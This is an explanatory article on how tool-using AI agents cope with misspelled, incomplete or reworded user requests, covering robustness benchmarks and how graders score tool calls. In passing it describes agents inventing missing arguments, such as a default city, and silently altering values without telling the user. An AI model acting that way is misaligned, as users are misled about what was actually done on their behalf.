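# How tool-using AI agents handle misspelled and noisy user requests

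## What happens when a typing error reaches an agent that uses tools?

A tool-using agent is a large language model that a developer has connected to other software, so that some of the text it produces runs programs that do things like look up a record, book a seat or send a message. The sample tools in *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, include one that fetches the weather for a place, one that retrieves account details for a user ID and one that issues a refund for a lost order. Users usually don't see these tools. They type a sentence in ordinary language, often in a hurry, and the agent has to turn it into a command exact enough for a computer to run.

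People mistype, misremember booking references and forget to say which Tuesday they mean. The harm depends largely on which part of the sentence contains the error. Following one request from beginning to end is the easiest way to see why.

### From a sentence to a tool call

Suppose a user asks a weather agent, "What's the weather in Columbia, MO?" The developer has described the weather tool in a schema, a machine-readable entry that gives the tool's name, its purpose and the parameters it takes. Written in the format of Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, the schema might look like this:

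```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current conditions in one US city.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and state, such as Boston, MA"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The last line marks the location as required in every call. A schema can also restrict a parameter to a fixed list of values, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit" for a unit of temperature.

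The developer's program sends the sentence and the schemas to the model together. Anthropic pastes the tool definitions into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input, so the user's words and the tools' names reach the model as parts of one long text. The model then either answers directly or calls a tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude makes a call when the request fits a tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation. Here it would pick the weather tool, fill in the one argument (the value for a parameter) and produce a tool call, which developers also call a function call:

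```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "input": { "location": "Columbia, MO" }
}
```

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with messy conditions, defines an agent's action as a tool name paired with a set of arguments.

The model does not run the weather lookup. The developer's program reads the call, finds the function with that name, runs it on those values and sends the result back to the model in a second request. The model then writes the reply that the user sees, or makes another call if the task needs one. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own machines, but the order of events is the same.)

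In Anthropic's worked example, the user asks about "San Francisco", and the model adds the state, writing "San Francisco, CA" in the call. Filling an argument always involves some interpretation, because the model has to write what the user probably meant in the form the schema requires. The same ability lets it correct a misspelled city, but also supply a city the user never mentioned.

### The same request with errors in it

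The request "Waht's teh wether in Columbia, MO?" contains surface typos. The errors are in ordinary words, and the one value the tool needs, the location, is spelled correctly. Zhou and colleagues give a more technical example, a request to "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" for a genetic variant with the ID rs6034464. The ID is intact, so the correct tool call is the same as it would be without the typos. Typos of this kind still lowered the accuracy of all 21 models the researchers tested, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

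A value error is a typo in something the tool call must contain, such as a name, number, date or identifier. "Colubmia, MO" is a value error that is easy to correct, since no other city in Missouri is a likely candidate. Typing "Columbia, MD" instead of "Columbia, MO" is harder to catch, because Maryland also has a Columbia, so one wrong letter produces a valid request for the weather in the wrong state. Similarly, a wrong digit in the genetic variant's ID leaves a sentence that reads just as well as the correct one.

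With an omission, the user leaves out the value and types only "What's the weather?" *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants an alarm to wake them up but does not say when. It also describes a similar problem, in which the user supplies a value that is not specific enough. For example, a user asks for the director of "The Matrix", but the title may match more than one film.

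Omissions may well be the most common of these problems. Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 real software services and then sorted the faulty ones. Of those, 56.0% lacked information that the service needed, 17.3% contained wrong information, 11.3% could refer to several things, and 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do. The volunteers were graduates with experience of language models who wrote the instructions on request, so these shares are at best a rough guide to what people type on a phone in a hurry. The classification also has no category for surface typos.

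The table lists several things the agent might do next with the weather request, assuming the user always means Columbia, Missouri.

| The user types | The agent's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Waht's teh wether in Columbia, MO?" | Calls the weather tool with "Columbia, MO" | Correct call |
| "Waht's teh wether in Columbia, MO?" | Calls a livestock register, on a farm's system that has one (a wether is a castrated ram) | Wrong tool |
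| "What's the weather in Colubmia, MO?" | Calls with "Columbia, MO" and does not mention the change | Silent repair |
| "What's the weather in Colubmia, MO?" | Calls with "Colubmia, MO" | Pass-through |
| "What's the weather in Columbia, MD?" | Calls with "Columbia, MD" | Pass-through, with no error message |
| "What's the weather?" | Calls with "New York, NY" | Invented value |
| "What's the weather?" | Asks which city the user means | Clarifying question |

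The New York row comes from Anthropic's documentation, which uses that answer to show what a Claude model might do when the user gives no location. The company describes its Opus models as much more likely to notice the gap and ask. Its Sonnet models might ask, especially if the developer prompts them to think first, or might infer "a reasonable value". Wang and colleagues observed the same tendency to make up missing arguments and attributed it to how language models learn, by predicting the next piece of text. On that account, a model supplies a plausible city because one tends to follow the word "location". Measurements are needed to establish how often current agents ask and how often they guess.

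An agent can reasonably correct an obvious typo such as "Colubmia" without asking the user. But if it changes a rare surname that the user spelled correctly, it may act on the wrong person's file. If the agent doesn't mention its corrections, the user can't tell which ones were right.

An agent can ask a clarifying question only if the developer allows it. Both companies have offered a setting that forces the model to call a tool. Anthropic notes that Claude models that accept the setting start their response with the tool call and can't write ordinary text before it. If a user asks "What's the weather?", an agent in that mode has to write something in the location field before it can reply to the user. Several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject the setting.

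### Why a tool call is less forgiving than a conversation

When a chatbot misspells a city in its answer, people usually correct the error in their heads without noticing. But a tool call goes to a program, which in many cases compares strings character by character, so the same misspelling may not match. This is why Wang and colleagues write that the arguments of a call "can hardly tolerate ambiguity".

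A developer posted *i have a qestion if i am using agents* on the community forum of LlamaIndex, an open-source framework for building agents. The post describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini, that answers questions from a table of the Quran's chapters (surahs) and its thirty reading divisions (juz). As a test, the developer asked "what juz is surah al fatina", with "fatina" in place of Fatihah, the opening chapter. The model called the right tool but passed it the words "a patina". The tool searched the column of chapter names for that exact string and returned an empty table, and the agent replied, "Sorry, I cannot answer your query."

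The agent turned a misspelled Arabic name into an English noun instead of passing the typo through unchanged. This looks like an attempted correction that took the query further from the intended name. Another forum member had answered the developer's first, general question by saying that most language models "just kind of understand" spelling errors, and in conversation they mostly do. A person who knew the subject would have understood "surah al fatina" at once, but the search function could not. The agent gave up after one empty result instead of looking at the names in the table.

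In that case the user at least learned that something had gone wrong. Other tools change things in the world. The sample code in OpenAI's guide includes a function that sends e-mail and takes the recipient's address as an argument, and a message can't be taken back once it has reached a stranger. Refunds and payments can be just as hard to undo. The user also normally sees only the agent's reply, not the call behind it. One of OpenAI's sample replies ends "I've sent that email to Bob," which would read the same if the address had belonged to a different Bob.

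### A misspelling that became a tool name

A typo can also corrupt the name of the tool, a part of the call the user doesn't write. As their real-world reason for testing typos, Zhou and colleagues cite a crash reported to LlamaIndex in 2023 (issue 7170 on the project's public bug tracker). By their account, the model copied a misspelled word from the user's request into the name of a tool. No tool had that name, and the dispatcher, the code that matches names to functions, crashed.

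Their paper gives the strings differently in two places. In the introduction, "occera_information" becomes "occrra_information", while in the table of evidence, "occrra" becomes "occcra". The exact strings are therefore in doubt, but the sequence of events is the same in both versions. The team did check that the contents of every report it cites matched, and replaced two others that failed the check.

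A user's misspelling can end up in the name of the tool an agent calls, even though users do not type tool names. This probably happens because the model receives the request and the list of tools in the same text, and writes a tool's name piece by piece, much as it writes any other word. If the tool's name contains the same unusual word as the request, the model may copy the user's misspelling. The effect depends on the developer's code. In OpenAI's sample code, a name that matches no tool raises an "Unknown function" error, which stops the program unless the developer has written code to catch it.

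A single bug report cannot show how often this happens, and the providers have since fixed much of the problem. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model to text that fits the schema as it writes. Anthropic guarantees that in this mode the tool name will be on the list and the arguments will have the right types. For example, a booking tool that takes a whole number of passengers will receive 2 rather than "two". OpenAI also has a strict mode and recommends that developers always enable it.

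Neither guarantee ensures that the values are the ones the user meant. "Columbia, MD" is a valid string, and June 1 is as valid a date as June 11. Limiting the passengers to between one and ten, as Anthropic does in one example, would stop a typo from booking 22 seats instead of two, but not from booking three. Strict mode could even make omissions harder to notice. Without it, a model might leave the location out of a call, and the program would visibly fail, as in the 2023 crash. Strict mode requires every call to include a location, so a model that calls the tool without knowing the city has to supply one anyway, though it can still ask the user instead of calling.

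### Where the intended value can be found

The number of spelling mistakes in a request is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. "Waht's teh wether" contains three mistakes but is harmless in nearly any setting, while the single mistake in "Columbia, MD" makes the request fail. The danger depends on whether the intended value can still be found, and where.

Sometimes the rest of the sentence and general knowledge are enough to correct a typing error. They show that "wether" means "weather" in a question about Columbia, and that "Colubmia, MO" means Columbia, Missouri. Nearly all surface typos can be corrected this way, as can many misspellings of famous names, arguably including "Surah al fatina". A capable model can make these corrections itself, but it has to use the corrected form in the tool call.

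In other cases the request alone doesn't show what the user meant, but data available through the agent's tools can. One request in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark concerns a hospital appointment and contains the misspelled names "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith". The hospital's list of doctors would show whether it employs a Smith, a Smythe or both. Similarly, if a customer mistypes an order number, the agent may be able to identify the order because the customer has only one open. To recover a value this way, the agent needs a lookup tool and has to use it before acting. Developers can sometimes make the lookup unnecessary. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in arguments the program already has, such as the number of an order that the customer has just picked from a menu.

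The remaining values are ones that only the user can supply, such as the missing time for the alarm. Wang and colleagues give another example, in which a user asks an agent to log in to Twitter and provides an e-mail address and a password, one of which may contain a typo. The agent can't work out the correct password from context. But a failed login or an empty time field gives it a reason to ask the user. It has no such reason with "Columbia, MD", because the city exists and the weather service returns a temperature, so the agent gives a user in Missouri the temperature in Maryland.

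## How much accuracy do agents lose to ordinary typos and rewording?

Typos reduce agents' accuracy more than rewording does. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, the most direct measurement, a few typos per request lowered the average model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Rewording the whole request lowered it by about 2, even though this changes far more of the text. Both figures are based on only 199 requests, and some of the typos appeared where the researchers did not want them.

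### How the typos got into the requests

The team took its 199 requests from five older tests of tool use: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. It kept only requests with one correct answer. Each request comes with a list of tools, between three and eight on average depending on the source. The model must produce the tool call straight away, and a program marks it right or wrong. The researchers call the test single-turn, but many of the API-Bank items include an earlier conversation between a user and an assistant, which the model must continue with the right call.

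A language model wrote the typos, following instructions to add "2–4 realistic typos that humans commonly make when typing quickly", such as swapped letters, doubled letters and hits on a neighbouring key. It was also told "DO NOT change any numbers, dates, proper nouns, or technical terms", so the test covers surface typos but not errors in values, such as a mistyped surname or a wrong date.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for most of their rewriting, but they found that stronger models tend to correct typos silently or refuse to add them. According to the main text, they therefore used the older GPT-4o mini to add typos. According to an appendix, however, GPT-5 mini produced most of the typos and GPT-4o mini produced a supplementary batch. The difference could matter a little, because if GPT-5 mini left some requests without typos, those requests would still count as misspelled and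 the measured loss would be too small.

For the second perturbation, a model rewrote each request in different words while keeping its meaning. It was again instructed to leave names, places, numbers and dates unchanged. For example, "Find the type of gene mutation based on" a certain ID became "Identify the kind of gene mutation associated with" the same ID.

### Did the typos stay out of the names and numbers?

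To check that the changes preserved meaning, the team drew 50 pairs of clean and misspelled requests at random and had a version of GPT-5 rate each pair from 1 to 5. A 5 means the two requests have identical intent and information, and a 3 means some value has become ambiguous. The misspelled pairs averaged 4.94, with 48 of the 50 scoring 5. Fifty reworded pairs averaged exactly 5.

One of the two imperfect typo pairs lost a point because "machines" became the singular "mchine". The other, the hospital appointment with "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", scored 3. The model that wrote the typos had changed the patient's and doctor's names against its instructions, so this request actually tests a value error.

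The audit found a damaged value in one of 50 pairs, a rate that would affect about four of the 199 requests. But 50 pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as about one in ten, or some 20 requests. Since the average model lost only about 15 requests to typos, the audit can't rule out that damaged values cause a good part of the loss.

The judge was also lenient. It gave full marks to "Fidn a Lndscape Architect who is experinced 5 yers in small space garden desgn", which contains five typos instead of the permitted two to four. One of them is in the profession, which a tool for finding professionals would presumably need as an argument. A model that copies "Lndscape Architect" into the call may well fail, even though a human reader would understand the request at once. The paper's own example of its typos also misspells a technical term, "Polymorphism".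 A program could check how many of the values required by the correct calls still appear intact in the 199 misspelled requests.

### The losses in 21 models

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that they could run on their own machines, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model produced the right call, and how many percentage points it lost under each perturbation. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

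| Model | Clean requests (%) | With typos (%) | Lost to typos (points) | Lost to rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 58.3 | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 67.3 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 64.3 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 65.3 | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.9 | 61.3 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 61.8 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 59.8 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
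| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 58.8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| ToolRL-DR-Mixed | 65.8 | 57.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| ToolRL-Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.4 | 62.8 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 60.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| TL-CodeLLaMA-2 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8 | 56.3 | 7.5 | gained 0.5 |
| ToolRL-Llama3.2-3B | 62.8 | 55.3 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 56.3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| SFT-Clean-4k-3B | 59.8 | 53.3 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
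| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.3 | 51.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 61.8 | 56.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| ToolRL-DR-Full | 64.3 | 60.3 | 4.0 | gained 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8 | 48.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Every model did worse with typos, by 7.7 points on average. LoopTool-8B, which its developers trained specially for tool use, fell from 142 correct calls to 116. o4-mini fell from 141 to 123, a net loss of about one in eight. Llama-3.2-3B lost only six, but it had got barely half of the requests right without typos.

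Larger models did not lose less accuracy. The three sizes of Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, lost 8.5, 10.6 and 10.1 points. The six models that lost 9 points or more are the six with the highest scores on clean requests. This is partly because a model with more correct answers has more to lose, and partly because a model that does well on the clean requests by luck will seem to have fallen further. Still, these figures give no evidence that models that use tools better are also better at ignoring typos.

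Rewording lowered accuracy much less than typos did, by an average of 2.1 points. With rewording, 18 of the 21 models lost accuracy, two gained and one stayed level, and every model lost more to typos. Most of the losses from rewording were small, but o4-mini lost 8.5 points, almost as much as it lost to typos. Zhou and colleagues do not explain this, and because o4-mini was the only closed model tested, it is hard to tell whether other commercial models would behave the same way.

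One likely reason typos hurt accuracy more than rewording is that language models process text in chunks of a few letters, and a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar chunks, while a paraphrase uses normal words. Another is that a misspelled word can end up in a tool call's argument, where a strict comparison marks it wrong. The researchers' counts of error types are for tool failures, so they don't show how much each explanation contributes here.

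### Where the figure of "less than 5%" comes from

The paper's abstract alone gives a different impression. It states that "observation perturbations reduce accuracy by less than 5%". *When Simulation Lies*, the version listed by the ICML 2026 conference, has the same sentence but uses the name RobustBench-TC for the benchmark.

The figure is correct, but it is an average over four kinds of change. Besides typos and reworded requests, "observation perturbations" include reworded descriptions of the tools and reworded descriptions of their parameters. Neither of these touches the user's message, and both did almost nothing, with average losses of 0.3 and 0.7 points. For LoopTool-8B, the model that typos hurt most, the calculation is

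(13.1 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 4 = 4.9 points.

The combined loss is below 5 points, even though the loss to typos alone is 13 points. Only two of the 21 models lose less than 5 points to typos alone.

Typos are nevertheless one of the milder problems in this benchmark. Tool failures such as timeouts lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average, and misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40. Zhou and colleagues also tested typos and misleading tools together on one small model, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B. Its accuracy was 6.9% with misleading tools, whether or not typos were added. Accuracy that low could hardly fall further, so the test can't show whether the two problems would add up in a stronger model.

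### What 199 requests can show

A different set of 199 requests would have given somewhat different results, so the researchers resampled their data 10,000 times to calculate a 95% interval for each loss. The intervals extend about 9 points in either direction. For o4-mini, the loss to typos is 9.0 points, plus or minus 9.0, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 18. Only five models have intervals that exclude zero: the two LoopTool models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the gaps between neighbouring rows in the table are far smaller than the uncertainty, so the table doesn't reliably show which model loses the least accuracy.

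The direction of the results is more informative, since all 21 models lost accuracy. If typos made no difference, each model would be about as likely to gain as to lose, and the chance of 21 losses would be about one in two million. That figure overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. All the models answered the same 199 requests with the same typos, and 17 of the 21 derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. But o4-mini and the three models with Llama ancestry also lost accuracy. The reworded requests provide a check on the method, because they went through the same kind of automatic rewriting and the same marking but did much less harm. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that these misspelled requests are harder for models of this kind, even though the size of the loss in any one model is uncertain.

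The intervals are also wider than they need to be. Each interval is about as wide as it would be if the model had answered two unrelated sets of requests. With *n* requests and shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of correct calls, the standard error of the difference between two separate samples is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

For o4-mini, with shares of 0.709 and 0.618, this gives 4.7 points, and thus a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, as in the paper. But o4-mini answered the same 199 requests twice, once clean and once with typos. Many requests are easy in both versions or too hard in both, and they tell us nothing about typos. A paired comparison sets them aside and looks only at the requests where the outcome changed. If *b* requests went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, the loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

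√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*.

For o4-mini, 18 more requests went from right to wrong than from wrong to right (*b* − *c* = 18). If the two counts were 24 and 6, the interval would shrink to about 5 points either way, and the 9-point loss would be clear. It would still be clear if the counts were 40 and 22. The team already uses a paired test to compare its own trained models with an earlier one, and could apply it to the typo results too.

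An agent's overall accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes which requests it gets right. The only observation failure that the paper works through in detail involves a reworded tool description rather than a typo. The user wants to book a meeting with everyone at the company Tencent who is not travelling, and asks the agent to make just one tool call. The only real tool available lists an organisation's members. Given the original description, ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it could not book the meeting but could at least fetch the list, which was the expected answer. Given the reworded description, it objected that the tool could not filter people by travel, and made no call. The model's overall accuracy was 63.8% with both the original and the reworded descriptions, so at least one other request must have gone from wrong to right.

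Some of these changes might have happened without the typos. Zhou and colleagues treat their models' answers as fixed because they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero for nearly all of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also used a temperature of zero where they could, but still found that agents often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on the next. They attribute this variation to computing details such as rounding errors and how many other requests a server is handling. Running the clean requests twice would show how many answers change without any typos. Random variation can't explain why all 21 models got worse, but it makes a single model's result less certain.

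### Messier requests for stronger agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested larger and newer models than most of those in the table. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so the study doesn't cover the models these companies released in the second half of 2026. The tasks are also longer. One set, GAIA, has 165 questions that an agent must answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The other has 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer and asks the agent to do things like change a booking.

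For each task, GPT-4o wrote five variants in a style that the researchers call naturalistic, with typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. Its instructions insist that all the original information must survive. The researchers then divide the agent's accuracy on the variants by its accuracy on the original wording:

prompt robustness = min( accuracy on variants / accuracy on originals, 1 ).

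A score of 1 means the messy wording did no measurable harm. By the same formula, o4-mini would score 0.87 and LoopTool-8B would score 0.82 on the typos in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark.

Scores varied substantially between models, and many models remained sensitive to changes in wording that should not matter. The latest models generally did a little better than earlier ones. Larger models also tended to be more robust, contrary to what the typo results above suggest. The two studies cover different size ranges, though. Zhou and colleagues' largest model has 32 billion parameters, and the companies' leading models are probably much larger.

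The findings also differ on what hurts agents most. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, tool failures did far more damage than typos. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of their agents coped well with tool failures and differed mainly in how well they handled changes in wording. Much of this discrepancy is probably due to how each team simulated failures. Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail every time and allowed one more attempt, while Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20% into tasks that left room to retry.

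Each variant combines several changes, so the study can't show how much of any loss is due to typos. Some variants may even be easier than the original. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a naturalistic version, the user writes "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris by name, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Variants like this would hide some of the harm from messy typing, and they can't be detected from the scores because the formula counts any improvement as 1. The airline results also come from very few tasks, each worth almost 4 percentage points.

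### Typos in questions to a shopping assistant

A third study, *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that changing individual characters in a question was often not enough to make a shopping assistant give an unhelpful answer. The assistant answers questions about 100 vacuum cleaners, nappies, sofas and televisions. The researchers built a system that searches for realistic questions that make it fail, rewriting them in ways that range from adding a stray letter to adopting the voice of a bargain hunter. They attribute the result to the robustness of current models, but mention it only briefly in an appendix and give no failure rate for it.

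The shopping assistant runs on Qwen3-8B, which lost 8.5 points to typos in the table above, a net loss of 17 requests out of 199. Typos usually did not make Qwen3-8B fail there either, so the two findings are consistent. The shopping study also defines success differently. Other language models judge whether the assistant's answer is helpful, so an answer that repeats a misspelled word can still pass, while a tool call with the same misspelling in an argument may not.

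Typos can also contribute to a failure that has another cause. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the system rewrites a question about a television, "How many audio inputs and can I use a 3.5mm cable?", as "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The assistant replied that the product has two audio inputs but did not answer the second half. The new question has two typos, but the system also dropped the "and" between the two questions, which may have contributed more to the incomplete answer than the spelling did. An appendix prints the question with "3.5m" in place of "3.5mm". If that is what the assistant received, the question also contained a wrong value.

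## How much of the measured loss comes from the scoring?

Benchmarks use grading programs to decide whether a tool call failed, and these programs sometimes reject calls that would have worked. In a 2025 experiment by two IBM researchers on reworded requests, such rejections probably explain most of the measured loss. The share is harder to estimate for typos, partly because some grading rules are too strict and others would accept a wrong value.

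### How a program grades a tool call

Graders usually score a single call by comparing it with a reference. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method that scales to thousands of functions. A parser turns the model's text into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the call with the function's name at the top and each argument on its own branch. The grader checks the name, then checks that each value matches an accepted one. Spacing and the order of named arguments don't affect the result.

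Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, an adaptation of the benchmark for a British government testing framework, reproduces a complete item. A user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. Misspelling "rolling" would not change the right answer. But if someone testing for value errors changed 20 to 200 in the request and kept the old reference, a model that copied the new number correctly would be marked wrong.

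A grader can also run the call and compare results, which is more lenient. A model could count the 15 rolls that are not sixes, using n=20, k=15 and p=0.4, and get the same probability, about 0.13%. This grader would accept that call, which would fail a comparison of arguments.

For longer tasks, many benchmarks compare the final state of a simulated database or file system with the state that the correct actions would have produced. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a spoken version of the leaderboard built with Berkeley, uses both state checks and response checks for its multi-turn tasks. An agent can still pass a state check after a detour, such as searching for "Dr. Smmith", finding nobody and then searching for "Dr. Smith". However, a weather lookup doesn't change the database, so a state check alone can't distinguish a lookup for Columbia, Missouri, from one for Columbia, Maryland.

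Other graders use a language model for the comparison. *PluginEval* (2026) rejects exact string matching as "inadequate" because arguments that are written differently can mean the same thing. Its judge receives the user's request, the model's calls and human-verified reference calls. The judge may use the request only to decide whether two values are equivalent, so a call that merely looks plausible should not pass.

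### IBM's 200 reworded requests

In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) took 200 single-turn items from BFCL and had Llama 3.1 70B reword each request, with instructions to preserve the meaning, "including numbers and names". One of the researchers read 50 of the reworded requests and found no changes in meaning or damaged values. They tested nine models that ranked near the top of the leaderboard in January 2025, and graded the calls by syntax tree without running them.

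The paper prints each loss as a percentage of the model's original accuracy:

relative loss = (original accuracy − reworded accuracy) / original accuracy.

The table recalculates this from the printed accuracies.

| Model | Original requests (%) | Reworded requests (%) | Points lost | Relative loss, recalculated (%) | Relative loss, as printed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 19 |
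| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 78.5 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 15 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 12.5 | 12.8 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8 |

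The paper prints a loss of 11% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the model's printed accuracies give 17%. All three of those accuracies, including one from a separate test with more tools, are identical to GPT-4o mini's, so they may have been copied by mistake, and the 11% could be right. DeepSeek's printed loss also doesn't match its accuracies, but it is only a percentage point too high. Zhou and colleagues cite the experiment as showing a loss of 13–19%. If Haiku's accuracies are correct, that range fits every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

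Taking the accuracies as printed, models lost an average of 13.9 points, or about 28 of 200 requests. That is more than six times the 2.1 points that models lost to rewording in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. The instructions for rewording probably account for much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues required names and numbers to stay fixed, while Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor asked only for the same meaning, and many of their rewordings changed the form of a name. The two studies also used different models, requests and grading rules, so the comparison is rough.

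### Why "Miami, FL" was wrong

One of the original requests asks for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days. The reworded version changes the place to "Miami,FL", so the agents wrote "Miami, FL" in the call. The grader accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location, so it marked the call as wrong.

The list of accepted values includes "FL", which could mean anywhere in Florida, but not "Miami, FL", which identifies both the city and the state. Most weather services would probably accept "Miami, FL", so the agents lost marks for a call that probably would have worked.

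Normalising the text before comparing it wouldn't help. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) uses a grader that normalises both values first, on 309 items from a later version of BFCL. If such a grader lowercases the text and removes spaces and commas, "Miami, FL" becomes "miamifl", which still matches none of "miami", "miamiflorida" and "fl". The grader would have to treat "FL" as "Florida", or someone would have to add "Miami, FL" as a fourth accepted answer.

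Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that mismatched values made up 70–90% of the errors, and they conclude that the grading caused most of the failures. This is plausible, but the count doesn't establish it. A mismatch is any value missing from the list of accepted values, which includes values that really are wrong, such as the wrong number of days for a forecast. The paper doesn't report how many of the mismatched values a person would have accepted, so 70–90% is an upper limit on the share of errors that unfair value matching could explain.

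Even so, it allows a rough estimate of the effect of rewording apart from changed values. If the same shares apply to the requests that models lost, then 10–30% of the average loss, or 1.4 to 4.2 points, came from something other than a mismatched value, such as a wrong tool. This range includes the 2.1 points from the benchmark in which names had to stay fixed. Going by the printed accuracies, the nine models made 358 wrong calls on the reworded requests, and one person could read them all to improve the estimate.

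### Five sets of rules in one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues used a parser that accepts calls in many formats. Their program then grades the calls for all 199 requests, using different rules depending on which benchmark supplied the request. None of the rules involves a model judge.

| Source | Requests | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 74 | The tool's name exactly; text values regardless of capitals; numbers after normalisation |
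| ToolEyes | 51 | The tool's name exactly, with partial credit for sequences of several tools |
| BFCL | 32 | The tool's name and required arguments exactly; optional arguments may be missing |
| RoTBench | 21 | The tool's name exactly, and the arguments field by field |
| ToolAlpaca | 21 | The tool's name, and a subset of the argument values |

The same call can therefore pass in one part of the benchmark and fail in another. For example, "columbia, mo" matches "Columbia, MO" under the API-Bank rule, but the RoTBench rule has no stated allowance for differences in capitalization.

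The description of the ToolEyes scoring rule doesn't mention argument values. If the scoring program follows that description, it can't detect a wrong value in 51 requests, about a quarter of the benchmark. For example, an agent asked "Pleas tell me teh definiton of teh word 'hello'" would get full marks even if it called the dictionary with "helo". The measured loss to typos may therefore be too small for these requests.

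Under the stricter rules, the measured loss may be too large, though a rejection isn't necessarily unfair. The request for a "Lndscape Architect" comes from BFCL, so a call that copies the typo will fail unless the accepted values include it. Failing the call is probably right if the search function compares strings exactly. If the function tolerates spelling errors, the call would have worked, and failing it is as unfair as failing "Miami, FL". The grader never runs a search, so it gives the same score in both cases. The published accuracies therefore don't show how much of the typo loss comes from scoring.

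### What is the correct argument for a misspelled name?

Scoring against a list of accepted values also assumes that the right answer to each request was fixed before anyone added the typos. But when the error is in a name, the right answer can depend on what the tool does with the name.

In the example of the hospital appointment with "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", the correct argument for the doctor is the spelling in the hospital's records. The same applies to "Jonh" if he is an existing patient. But if the tool creates a new patient record, there is no stored name to compare, and the only evidence is what the user typed. "Jonh" is still more likely to be a typo than a name. "Jhon", which looks like the same kind of typo, is a common first name in Colombia, so an agent asked to add Jhon Restrepo to an address book should keep the spelling.

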